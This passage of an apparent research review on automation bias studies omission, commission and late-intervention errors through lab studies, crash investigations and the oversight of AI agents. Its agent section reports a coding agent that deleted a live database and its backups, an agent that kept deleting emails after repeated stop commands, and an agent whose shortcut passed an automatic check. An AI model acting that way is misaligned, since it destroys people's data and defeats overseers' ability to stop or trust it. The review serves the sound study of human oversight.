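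Early action has caused trouble in real plants. Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues list a 1985 event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed. An operator started the backup pumps by hand before they would have started automatically. This isolated the steam generators, and both backup pumps failed. If operators were scored only on speed, this one would have scored well.

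We can estimate how much faster intervention is worth for the tank. As before, suppose that an overflow costs $1,000, that closing the inlet needlessly costs $50, and that the sensor sticks once in 100 runs. Removing the 20-second delay lowers the chance of an overflow when the sensor sticks from 18.6% to 3.7%, which saves about $149 per stuck sensor, or $1.49 per run. That would pay for about three needless closings in 100 runs. If supervisors became faster by closing the inlet at every small doubt, and this caused more needless closings than that, the plant would be better off with the slower supervisors.

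A late but successful intervention is sometimes the best available choice, as it was for the supervisor who noticed the disagreement at 67 seconds and watched the instruments before closing the valve. This intervention was late, but criticising the supervisor for it would be a mistake.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat lateness as proof of poor judgement, and to count unneeded interventions alongside late ones. Lateness is still worth recording, because if records don't distinguish late successes from timely ones, nobody can tell whether supervisors have good reasons to wait or how much risk they take by waiting.

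### When a late success costs nothing

Suppose the tank works equally well with any amount of water up to 400 litres, the valve never jams, and the supervisor has no other work. The harm then no longer grows while the water rises, so closing the valve at 92 seconds turns out no worse than closing it at 70.

But the supervisor did not know in advance that the tank would last 100 seconds, so the late success was partly luck. If the time to overflow averages 100 seconds with an SD of 10, the tank had a 21% chance of overflowing before 92 seconds and only a 0.1% chance before 70. With an overflow costing $1,000, waiting until 92 seconds meant an expected loss of about $210, even though the actual loss was zero.

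The objection is much stronger when the supervisor has plenty of time. If the tank took 10 minutes to overflow, give or take 10 seconds, closing the valve at 92 seconds would carry almost no risk. By Swain's definition, the delay would not be an error, because it neither reduced the tank's ability to hold the water nor had any real potential to do so. An 80-second target would be too strict, and whoever set it should move it later instead of asking the supervisor to hurry.

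## Do the same conditions and remedies affect all three errors?

A plant manager who wants fewer overflows could train the supervisors, make the alarm more sensitive, or require them to check the gauge before every action. If all three errors have the same cause, such as too much trust in the machine, a remedy for one should also reduce the others. If the causes differ, it might leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

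Researchers can test whether the same conditions affect all three errors by changing one condition and counting each error separately. If training reduces commission errors but not omission errors, that is weak evidence that the two have different causes, because omissions may already have been rare or the experiment may have been too small to show a modest change. The evidence is much stronger if another remedy reduces omission errors but not commission errors.

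### Obeying alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. Neither is an error in itself, but too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors.

As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compliance should depend on how likely a fault is when the alarm sounds, and reliance on how likely it is that all is well when the alarm is silent. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks in 100 of 10,000 runs. The table compares the controller's self-test, which reports 95% of stuck sensors and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal runs, with a more sensitive version that reports 99% and gives a false alarm in 5%.

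| | Original self-test | More sensitive self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensors reported | 95 | 99 |
| Stuck sensors not reported | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 49% | 17% |
| Chance of a stuck sensor when there is no alarm | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 9,400 |

The more sensitive self-test gives supervisors less reason to obey an alarm and more reason to trust silence. If people respond accordingly, frequent false alarms should make them answer alarms slowly or ignore them, and frequent misses should make them watch the gauge themselves and neglect their other work. If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should not change what people do during silence, and misses should not change how they respond to alarms.

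*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested these predictions with 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 40% of trials. In one group the errors were all false alarms, and in the other they were all missed failures. The researchers told these students which kind of error to expect.

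| Measure | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms answered | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Average time to answer a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| False alarms obeyed | Not applicable | 35% | Not applicable |
| Unreported failures missed | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5% |
| Failure reported in a normal trial with no alarm | 7% | 8% | 18% |

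As predicted, students whose alarm missed some failures caught nearly all of those failures by watching the gauge, and they still responded to true alarms as quickly as students with a perfect alarm.

False alarms affected both kinds of behaviour. They slowed responses to true alarms, as predicted, but the students also tracked the target poorly while the alarm was silent. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with no more than 131 for students with a perfect alarm or none. They were probably watching the gauge, even though this alarm never missed a failure.

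The response times are useful because they measure delay separately from the other errors. False alarms made students four times slower to answer true alarms but barely changed the share they answered, so a count of unanswered alarms would have shown almost no effect. The extra 1.3 seconds did no harm in this task, where students had at least 18 seconds to respond, but it would have mattered to the drivers on the Volvo test track.

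Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when both kinds of mistake occurred together. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red cue before an image meant that the digit was probably there, and a green cue meant that it probably wasn't. The accuracy of the green cues didn't affect how students used the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students stopped relying on the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct.

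These students saw a cue for every image and learned after every answer whether they were right, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. It therefore seems unlikely that the result arose because people notice false alarms more. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm. People with that fear would stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they lost any trust in the system.

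Eye movements also link false alarms to closer monitoring. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where pilots looked while flying a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention from their other tasks to the system gauges, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

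Compliance and reliance therefore overlap. False alarms might reduce omission errors, because people who don't assume that all is well when no alarm sounds keep checking. Dixon and colleagues could not test this, because the system that gave their students false alarms also reported every failure.

### Explaining the errors to people

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) links automation bias to a general tendency to choose whatever takes the least mental effort. If this tendency causes both commission and omission errors, a warning that makes people work harder should reduce both.

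The experiment behind that article, which Skitka also describes in the NASA report, tested several such remedies. It used the same flight simulation and monitoring aid as the earlier comparison of people with and without an aid. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. Over four flights, the aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions.

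Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check them, but was first taught what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Explaining the errors to students was the only measure that made a significant difference, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received the explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could check. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events. Training, the "Verify" prompt and a second crew member had no significant effect on these omissions.

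This result is not decisive, because an experiment of this size would detect a one-third reduction in omissions, matching the reduction in commissions, only about three times in ten. It is also unclear how much the explanation helped beyond the order to check. Skitka reports a significant difference between those two groups, but with about 32 crews in each and such widely spread scores, a gap of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance.

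Still, training could plausibly help more with commission errors, because receiving an instruction from the aid can remind a student to check it. When the aid doesn't report an event, the student has to remember to look at the gauges without a reminder, while busy with the joystick.

Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either error. A second person watching should help, but people may also make less effort when they share responsibility, and the two effects could have cancelled each other out. The multiplication problems also left the co-pilots less time to watch.

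Mosier and colleagues found in a companion study with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. But Skitka notes that the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone. It therefore shows that crews make these errors, but not whether they make them as often as individuals do.

### Letting people see the system fail

All of Skitka's students had heard that the aid could make mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing the mistakes works better than hearing about them. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system like the one in Manzey's later diagnosis experiments. They excluded one student who did not follow the instructions.

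The researchers warned everyone that the automated aid could fail. For one group, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure these students found out. In the test that followed, the aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
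| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked at the system more often while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them missed the first unreported fault. Almost the same share of each group missed the second. The other group seems to have learned from a single missed alarm during the test that the aid could fail to report a fault, which their training had not shown them.

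The experience did not make students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. On average, participants opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. About 74% followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups.

That last comparison is weak because both groups had experienced missed alarms by the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, so they might have looked the same even if missed alarms made people more careful about diagnoses. The readings that students opened during the first nine faults are better evidence, since only one group had experienced missed alarms at that stage.

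Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. The two experiments come close to the stronger test, because each kind of failure changed only one kind of checking. They used similar simulations, so they are easier to compare with each other than with Skitka's. However, the finding about silence in the 2006 experiment came from an exploratory analysis.

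Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. They add that people who made one error were no more likely to make the other. However, only six of the 23 participants avoided the commission error, which is too few to reveal much of a link.

Both errors could still come from too little checking. People may learn separately how far to trust each function of a system, so that after it fails to raise an alarm, they stop assuming that no alarm means no fault but still trust its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function.

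Such training may not help people who already check but miss the problem. About 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The programmers in the AI coding study would not have learned what to test for from a general reason to distrust the agent. Alberdi et al. (2009) note, however, that people often attribute omission errors to complacency, and that a designer who accepts this may see complacency as the main risk.

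### One faulty system, both errors

Some failures produce omission and commission errors together. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to each prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Every patient's list included one medicine unsafe for that patient. The prescribing software gave no alerts for three patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students could look up any medicine in a reference, and the researchers had told them to trust the reference over the alerts.

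| Software | Unsafe medicine not caught | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Both errors were common when the alerts were wrong. Students without alerts also missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines, perhaps because they did not know enough about them, but they rarely withheld a safe one. So most of the omissions might have happened without the faulty software, but few of the commissions would have.

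The two errors may also have influenced each other. The false alert and the missing alert always came together, and each patient had exactly one unsafe medicine. A student who removed the wrongly flagged medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed cases with only a false alert and cases with only a missing one.

Lyell and colleagues also tested whether interruptions or more complicated cases made the errors more common. Many researchers had believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, as in the 1993 flight experiment. A review by Lyell and Coiera found it in some single tasks too. They suggested that the bias depends on how hard the automation is to check, and that the difficulties of simultaneous tasks add up.

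The simple cases in the prescribing experiment had three medicines and six pieces of information that a student might need to consider. The complicated ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation.

| Type of case, with wrong alerts | Unsafe medicine not caught | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
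| Simple | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complicated | 75.0% | 64.2% |

None of these differences was significant. This is only weak evidence against the review's explanation, because the complicated cases may not have been harder to check. Students without alerts missed the unsafe medicine about equally often in simple and complicated cases (46% and 48%). Students also needed to look up only the flagged medicine to check a false alert, however many others were on the list.

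The interruption appeared only when a student had the drug reference open. When the alerts were wrong, it appeared for 116 of the 120 students, so nearly all of them had looked something up, yet most still made both errors. Some may have looked up the wrong medicine, and others may have read the right entry without seeing what it implied.

Other conditions may make one error more likely than the other. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is strongest in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the software makes it easy to accept its advice without checking. Easy acceptance should mainly increase commission errors, because when the system gives no alert, there is no advice to accept. The prescribing software may have had this effect, since students had to give a reason for keeping a flagged medicine but not for removing it.

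### When one remedy causes another error

In 10,000 runs, the more sensitive self-test for the tank would detect four more stuck sensors but also raise 396 more false alarms. At the earlier costs of $1,000 per overflow and $50 per needless closing, supervisors who obeyed every alarm would save $4,000 and waste $19,800. They could avoid most of the waste by checking the gauge first, but each check takes time.

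Dixon and colleagues found that students obeyed some false alarms and answered true ones more slowly. But removing alerts can increase omissions, because correct alerts prevented most of them in the prescribing experiment.

Teaching people to distrust an alarm's silence can lead them to intervene unnecessarily. In Dixon's study, students with the miss-prone alarm reported a failure in 18% of the trials where the alarm was silent and nothing was wrong, compared with 7% for students with a perfect alarm. Each group had only about eight students, so these rates are rough. Too little trust can also make people's judgments worse. In Wiczorek's study, students in all four groups would have judged the images better by obeying every cue.

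The drawbacks of Bahner's training are less clear. The extra readings may have taken time from the students' two other tasks, but Bahner and colleagues do not report how well the students did on those tasks. Skitka does not report whether the students who learned about commission errors also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

Compulsory checking should slow people down, but the evidence is indirect. Dixon and colleagues inferred from the slow responses that students were double-checking the gauge after each alarm. Careful participants in the AI coding study also took longer, but they had chosen to check. A direct test would require some people to check, leave others free to act, and time both groups. Skitka's order to verify could have provided this test, but the report gives no response times, and the order did not significantly reduce either error. Making people commit to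 their own answer first, another form of compulsory checking, did not protect participants in the heart-sound trial from wrong advice.

A rule that supervisors must compare the tank's instruments for 10 seconds before touching the valve would prevent the flood that followed the false leak message. But a supervisor who noticed a stuck sensor late could not spare those 10 seconds. The manager could avoid this conflict by requiring the comparison only before opening the inlet, since closing it needlessly does little harm.

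Researchers know least about how these remedies affect late interventions, because most studies recorded only whether people responded. Lyell and colleagues counted omission and commission errors but did not measure how long students took to find an unsafe medicine. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission if the student had not acknowledged the fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range, so a student who noticed the fault a few seconds later counted the same as one who never noticed it. Part of the fall in omissions from 80% to 18% may therefore come from students who would otherwise have found the fault, but too late.

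## What harm do the three errors do outside the laboratory?

Nobody was harmed in the experiments described so far, but accident investigations show what the same errors can do in real use. Some investigations reconstruct the supervisor's behaviour to a fraction of a second. They also examine the contribution of the system's design and the company's rules, which experimenters usually hold constant.

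### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough detail to place both the system and the operator on one timeline.

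| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
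| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At 43 mph, it would have needed about 20 metres to stop, so the operator had to start braking about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The operator looked up at about that moment and still needed time to react. Swerving slightly later might still have avoided the pedestrian, and even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

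An attentive operator's time to react would have depended on when the pedestrian became visible. She appears in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, which would have left less than a second to react. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably further there than in the video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

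Judged by its timing, this was a late intervention that failed. If the operator had started steering 0.03 seconds later, it would have been an omission. In either case, the cause would have been that she was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down, on the same road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds and did no harm.

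Uber's design left almost everything to the operator. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movements. Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. The alert came when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian, too late for anyone to avoid her.

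Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these functions might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

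### Three crews and one fault

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews fought the automation from the start. MCAS, the flight-control function described earlier, pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Pilots could counter each push with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again about five seconds after they released it. To stop it permanently, they had to cut the electric power to the trim system, which sets the angle of the horizontal tail.

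Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and start to counter it within about four seconds. According to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to do so in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Three airline crews later faced unwanted MCAS movements in flight.

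| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Cut the trim power after several automatic nose-down movements | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered MCAS more than 20 times but never cut the power | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Cut the power about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the trim, but later restored it | All 157 people on board died |

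If the target was to deal with the fault within seconds, the first Lion Air crew's decisive action was late, but it succeeded. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what was wrong. The second crew did not make an omission error in this report's sense. The captain kept correcting the trim, but neither pilot identified the fault that made the corrections necessary. The aircraft dived after the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter.

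The Ethiopian crew took the right action within a minute, but the trim was already far out of position and the aircraft was flying fast, so they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. When they restored electrical power to the trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The point of no return for this flight is hard to identify because it depended on speed as well as time, and the crew had left the engines near take-off power. US and French investigators argued that the Ethiopian final report included too little about the crew's performance.

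Even so, the four-second assumption was poorly founded. In a separate 2019 report on the assumptions behind the certification, NTSB investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted trim movement alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, including a continuously shaking control column. A target time should be based on the responses of people facing everything that the fault will present to them. Boeing's assumption made the aircraft look safer than it was, because in the safety assessment a quick response from the pilots was supposed to make up for the reliance on a single sensor.

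### Following the wrong position for 34 hours

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. According to the NTSB's 1997 report, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had separated soon after departure. The receiver began estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading, and kept sending positions to the autopilot. It indicated the change only with small letters on its display and a brief chirp. Over about 34 hours, wind and current carried the ship roughly 17 miles off course.

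The officers plotted the displayed positions on their chart and kept to the planned route. A second navigation receiver on the bridge, which used radio signals from shore, could have shown them the error, but they did not regularly compare the two receivers. In the last few hours, one officer mistook a radar echo for a buoy he was expecting. Another told the captain that the ship had passed the next buoy, although he had not seen it. Lookouts reported lights that did not fit the supposed position, but the officers did not change course.

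This was a commission error, but it also had something in common with an omission, since the officers did not notice that the GPS had stopped working, and the failure was barely visible on its display. The two errors are easier to tell apart in laboratory tasks than on a long voyage.

The ship's accident hurt nobody and caused about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The Tempe operator looked away for about five seconds, and a woman died. The harm in these cases seems to have depended less on the type of error than on what stood in the way and how soon the damage became irreversible. The ship's officers had many chances to correct their mistake, which is common with commission errors that do their damage slowly. The supervisor who opened the tank's inlet on false advice had only 40 seconds to correct the mistake.

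### Supervised cars on ordinary roads

Cars sold today can steer and control their speed, but many of these systems still require the driver to watch the road. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation into one of them, Tesla's Autopilot. Its investigators had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

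The investigators could judge how long the hazard had been visible in 109 Autopilot crashes. It had been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. Drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments had about three seconds after the lead car swerved, and most avoided the object. Drivers in many of the Autopilot crashes therefore seem to have had a chance to avoid them. But NHTSA described drivers as taking "no or late" evasive action, which does not separate omissions from failed late interventions.

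An early fatal crash, in Florida in 2016, shows how little a driver may supervise an automated car. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. NHTSA's reconstruction indicated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash.

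Crash files cannot show what drivers usually do. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking back control from driver-assistance systems in everyday traffic. They removed planned turns, lane changes and stops at junctions, leaving 6,206 takeovers for analysis.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started before the system disengaged. The median driver was only 0.08 seconds ahead, so the two events were almost simultaneous. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. More importantly, in 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the other vehicle if both kept their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds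 before.

This does not mean that 78.5% of those drivers were late, because braking often switches the system off and a car takes time to slow down. The most dangerous moment will therefore often come after a timely takeover. The vehicle ahead may also have braked harder in the meantime. Wang and Zhou did not set a target time, and the recordings do not establish which takeovers were necessary. But as in the takeover studies described earlier, the danger continued after the driver's first action. The researchers estimated that the median conflict took about two seconds after disengagement to resolve.

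The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the driver took over. In 97 cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, delayed or inconsistent in the recorded signals. Some of these may have been silent failures, although the recordings do not show the cause.

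### Too late, or never in time?

The supervisor of an AI agent may have even less time than a driver. A supervisor is late if they did not act by the target when a competent, attentive person could have. If the point of no return comes before even such a person could respond, the supervisor has no usable window. For example, if water ran into the tank ten times as fast, the tank would overflow 10 seconds after the sensor stuck. Someone who needed 25 seconds to diagnose the fault and close the valve could not prevent that, however closely they watched. A slower inlet or a larger tank would help, but training the supervisor would not.

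*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. A coding agent working on a routine task used an access token with broader permissions than its purpose required. In about nine seconds, it deleted a company's live database and all the backups stored with it. A person watching the agent would have had to read the command, understand what it would destroy and stop it within that time. The company could have prevented the loss by limiting what the token could do, but asking supervisors to be more vigilant would probably not have helped.

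In another case, a safety researcher at Meta saw an agent start to delete the emails in her inbox. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem and chosen the right action, but the intervention was delayed because her first means of stopping the agent did not work.

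These cases come from a collection of 695 incidents that the researchers drew from two public databases. They sorted the failures into 12 types, including:

- "No timely intervention", where a failure is visible but people have no meaningful opportunity to stop it before it takes effect. They found this in 60 incidents.
- "Intervention or handoff failure", where somebody recognises the problem but cannot regain control. They found this in 42 incidents.

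The counts are of incidents, and one incident can belong to several types. They add up to 1,142 across all 12 types, or about 1.6 per incident, so the 60 and the 42 may overlap and we cannot add them to get 102 separate incidents. Neither figure is the number of supervisors who intervened late. The first type includes cases with a very late window and cases with none, and the definition leaves out cases in which people had plenty of time and did not use it. Some of those cases may be among the 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed before it affected later actions or other people.

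Of the 60 incidents without a timely intervention, 54 involved agents working with high autonomy. Timely intervention was missing from 22% of all high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. This fits the idea that people have less chance to step in when an agent completes more work between their inputs. But Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, because the figures describe what journalists and others chose to report. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so they involve different products as well as more autonomy.

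### Approving without reading

Many agents give people time to intervene by asking for permission before they run a command or change a file. This would have given the owner of the deleted database unlimited time to refuse. Asking for permission only helps if people read the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

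It is easy to understand why users approve an agent's permission requests without reading them carefully. If an agent makes 300 requests in a session and each takes 10 seconds to check, the user spends 50 minutes checking. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

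*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval did not give the user enough information to judge it. These groups overlap, since they add up to more than 105.

The two groups are prone to different errors. A user who has switched off the requests cannot approve a harmful action but can still fail to notice one, which would be an omission. A user who approves a harmful request without checking it makes a commission error, if there was something to check. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, and the command does not show what the file contains. Reading the file would take the user far longer than 10 seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human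 Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in real products show only a single-line command of this kind.

People also approve harmful actions even when they are asked about each one. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than case-by-case approval did. In their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues found that people's scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants.

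Reducing the number of requests may help more. Anthropic has reported that its coding agent made 84% fewer requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. In the example above, that would leave 48 requests and 8 minutes of reading. The protection then depends on whoever set the sandbox's limits, because the agent no longer asks before acting within them.

Reading the record of an agent's work afterwards can take a long time too. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh mention a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words per minute, a person would need half an hour to read them.

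Passi and Singh did fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute, in a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its ordinary tasks. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its results fell within the permitted range, so it passed the automatic check. When the team examined its method, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

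A supervisor who checked only the results would have missed the shortcut, which would have caused no trouble until the agent tried it on a less typical fly. It did no harm here because the team was running a test and examined the method. Passi and Singh argue that timely intervention depends on three other conditions: people must know what the system can and cannot do, be able to see what it is doing, and have enough control over it.

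### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that help to decide who gets a job or a loan, and some safety components of machines and vehicles. An ordinary coding agent would often fall outside this group. The people who oversee a high-risk system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

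- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The list addresses omissions through monitoring and commissions through awareness of automation bias, but it addresses late intervention less directly. A stop command that the system ignores would not satisfy the last requirement, but the article does not specify how much time the supervisor must have before the harm becomes irreversible. A provider could argue that the general requirement of effective oversight covers this timing. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules for describing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether people can realistically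 do it at each decision.

These requirements do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems whose uses are listed in the Act will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate will apply from 2 August 2028.

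### The rescues that nobody investigates

Nearly all of these cases became known because something went wrong. When a supervisor catches a failure, there is usually no wreckage, complaint or official investigation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear in the databases they used. Errors that nobody notices do not appear either, so the records also miss harmless omissions.

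This makes late interventions look worse than they are. In the earlier calculation for the tank, supervisors working at the usual speed responded late to about 16 of every 100 stuck sensors and still prevented the overflow in about 12 of those cases. An investigator who saw only the overflows would study the other four and might conclude that late intervention always fails. The investigator also couldn't work out how often supervisors fail, because the 96 stuck sensors that did no harm would be missing from the file.

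About 19 minutes before the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She responded promptly to that warning, but failed to prevent the later crash, when the system did not prompt her to take over. Her earlier takeover would have gone unnoticed outside the company if investigators had not examined the whole trip after the pedestrian's death.

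Databases could make comparisons easier, even without more reports, by recording more detail about each case. The two that Wang and colleagues used do not record how autonomous the agent was, whether it needed approval or whether anyone could undo the result. Without these details, a reader often cannot tell whether a supervisor intervened too late or never had a chance to intervene in time.

A rescue can lead to later harm if the crew does not record how they did it. After Lion Air 043 landed safely, the crew reported some of the faulty readings, but they did not write in the aircraft's log that the control column had been shaking continuously or that they had cut the power to the trim. Neither the mechanics who worked on the aircraft overnight nor the crew of the next day's flight, Lion Air 610, knew what had saved the previous flight. Indonesian investigators listed this missing information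 among the factors that contributed to the crash of Lion Air 610.

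## How can an experiment bring about each error?

Accident files leave out most of the failures that supervisors catch. An experimenter can avoid this gap by staging the same failure for many people and recording what each does. But each error can occur only under certain conditions, and many experiments make at least one error impossible.

### A recipe for each error

To produce omission errors, an experimenter needs a real problem that the aid does not report but another display shows. The automation must also be unable to solve the problem itself, because otherwise doing nothing may be the right response.

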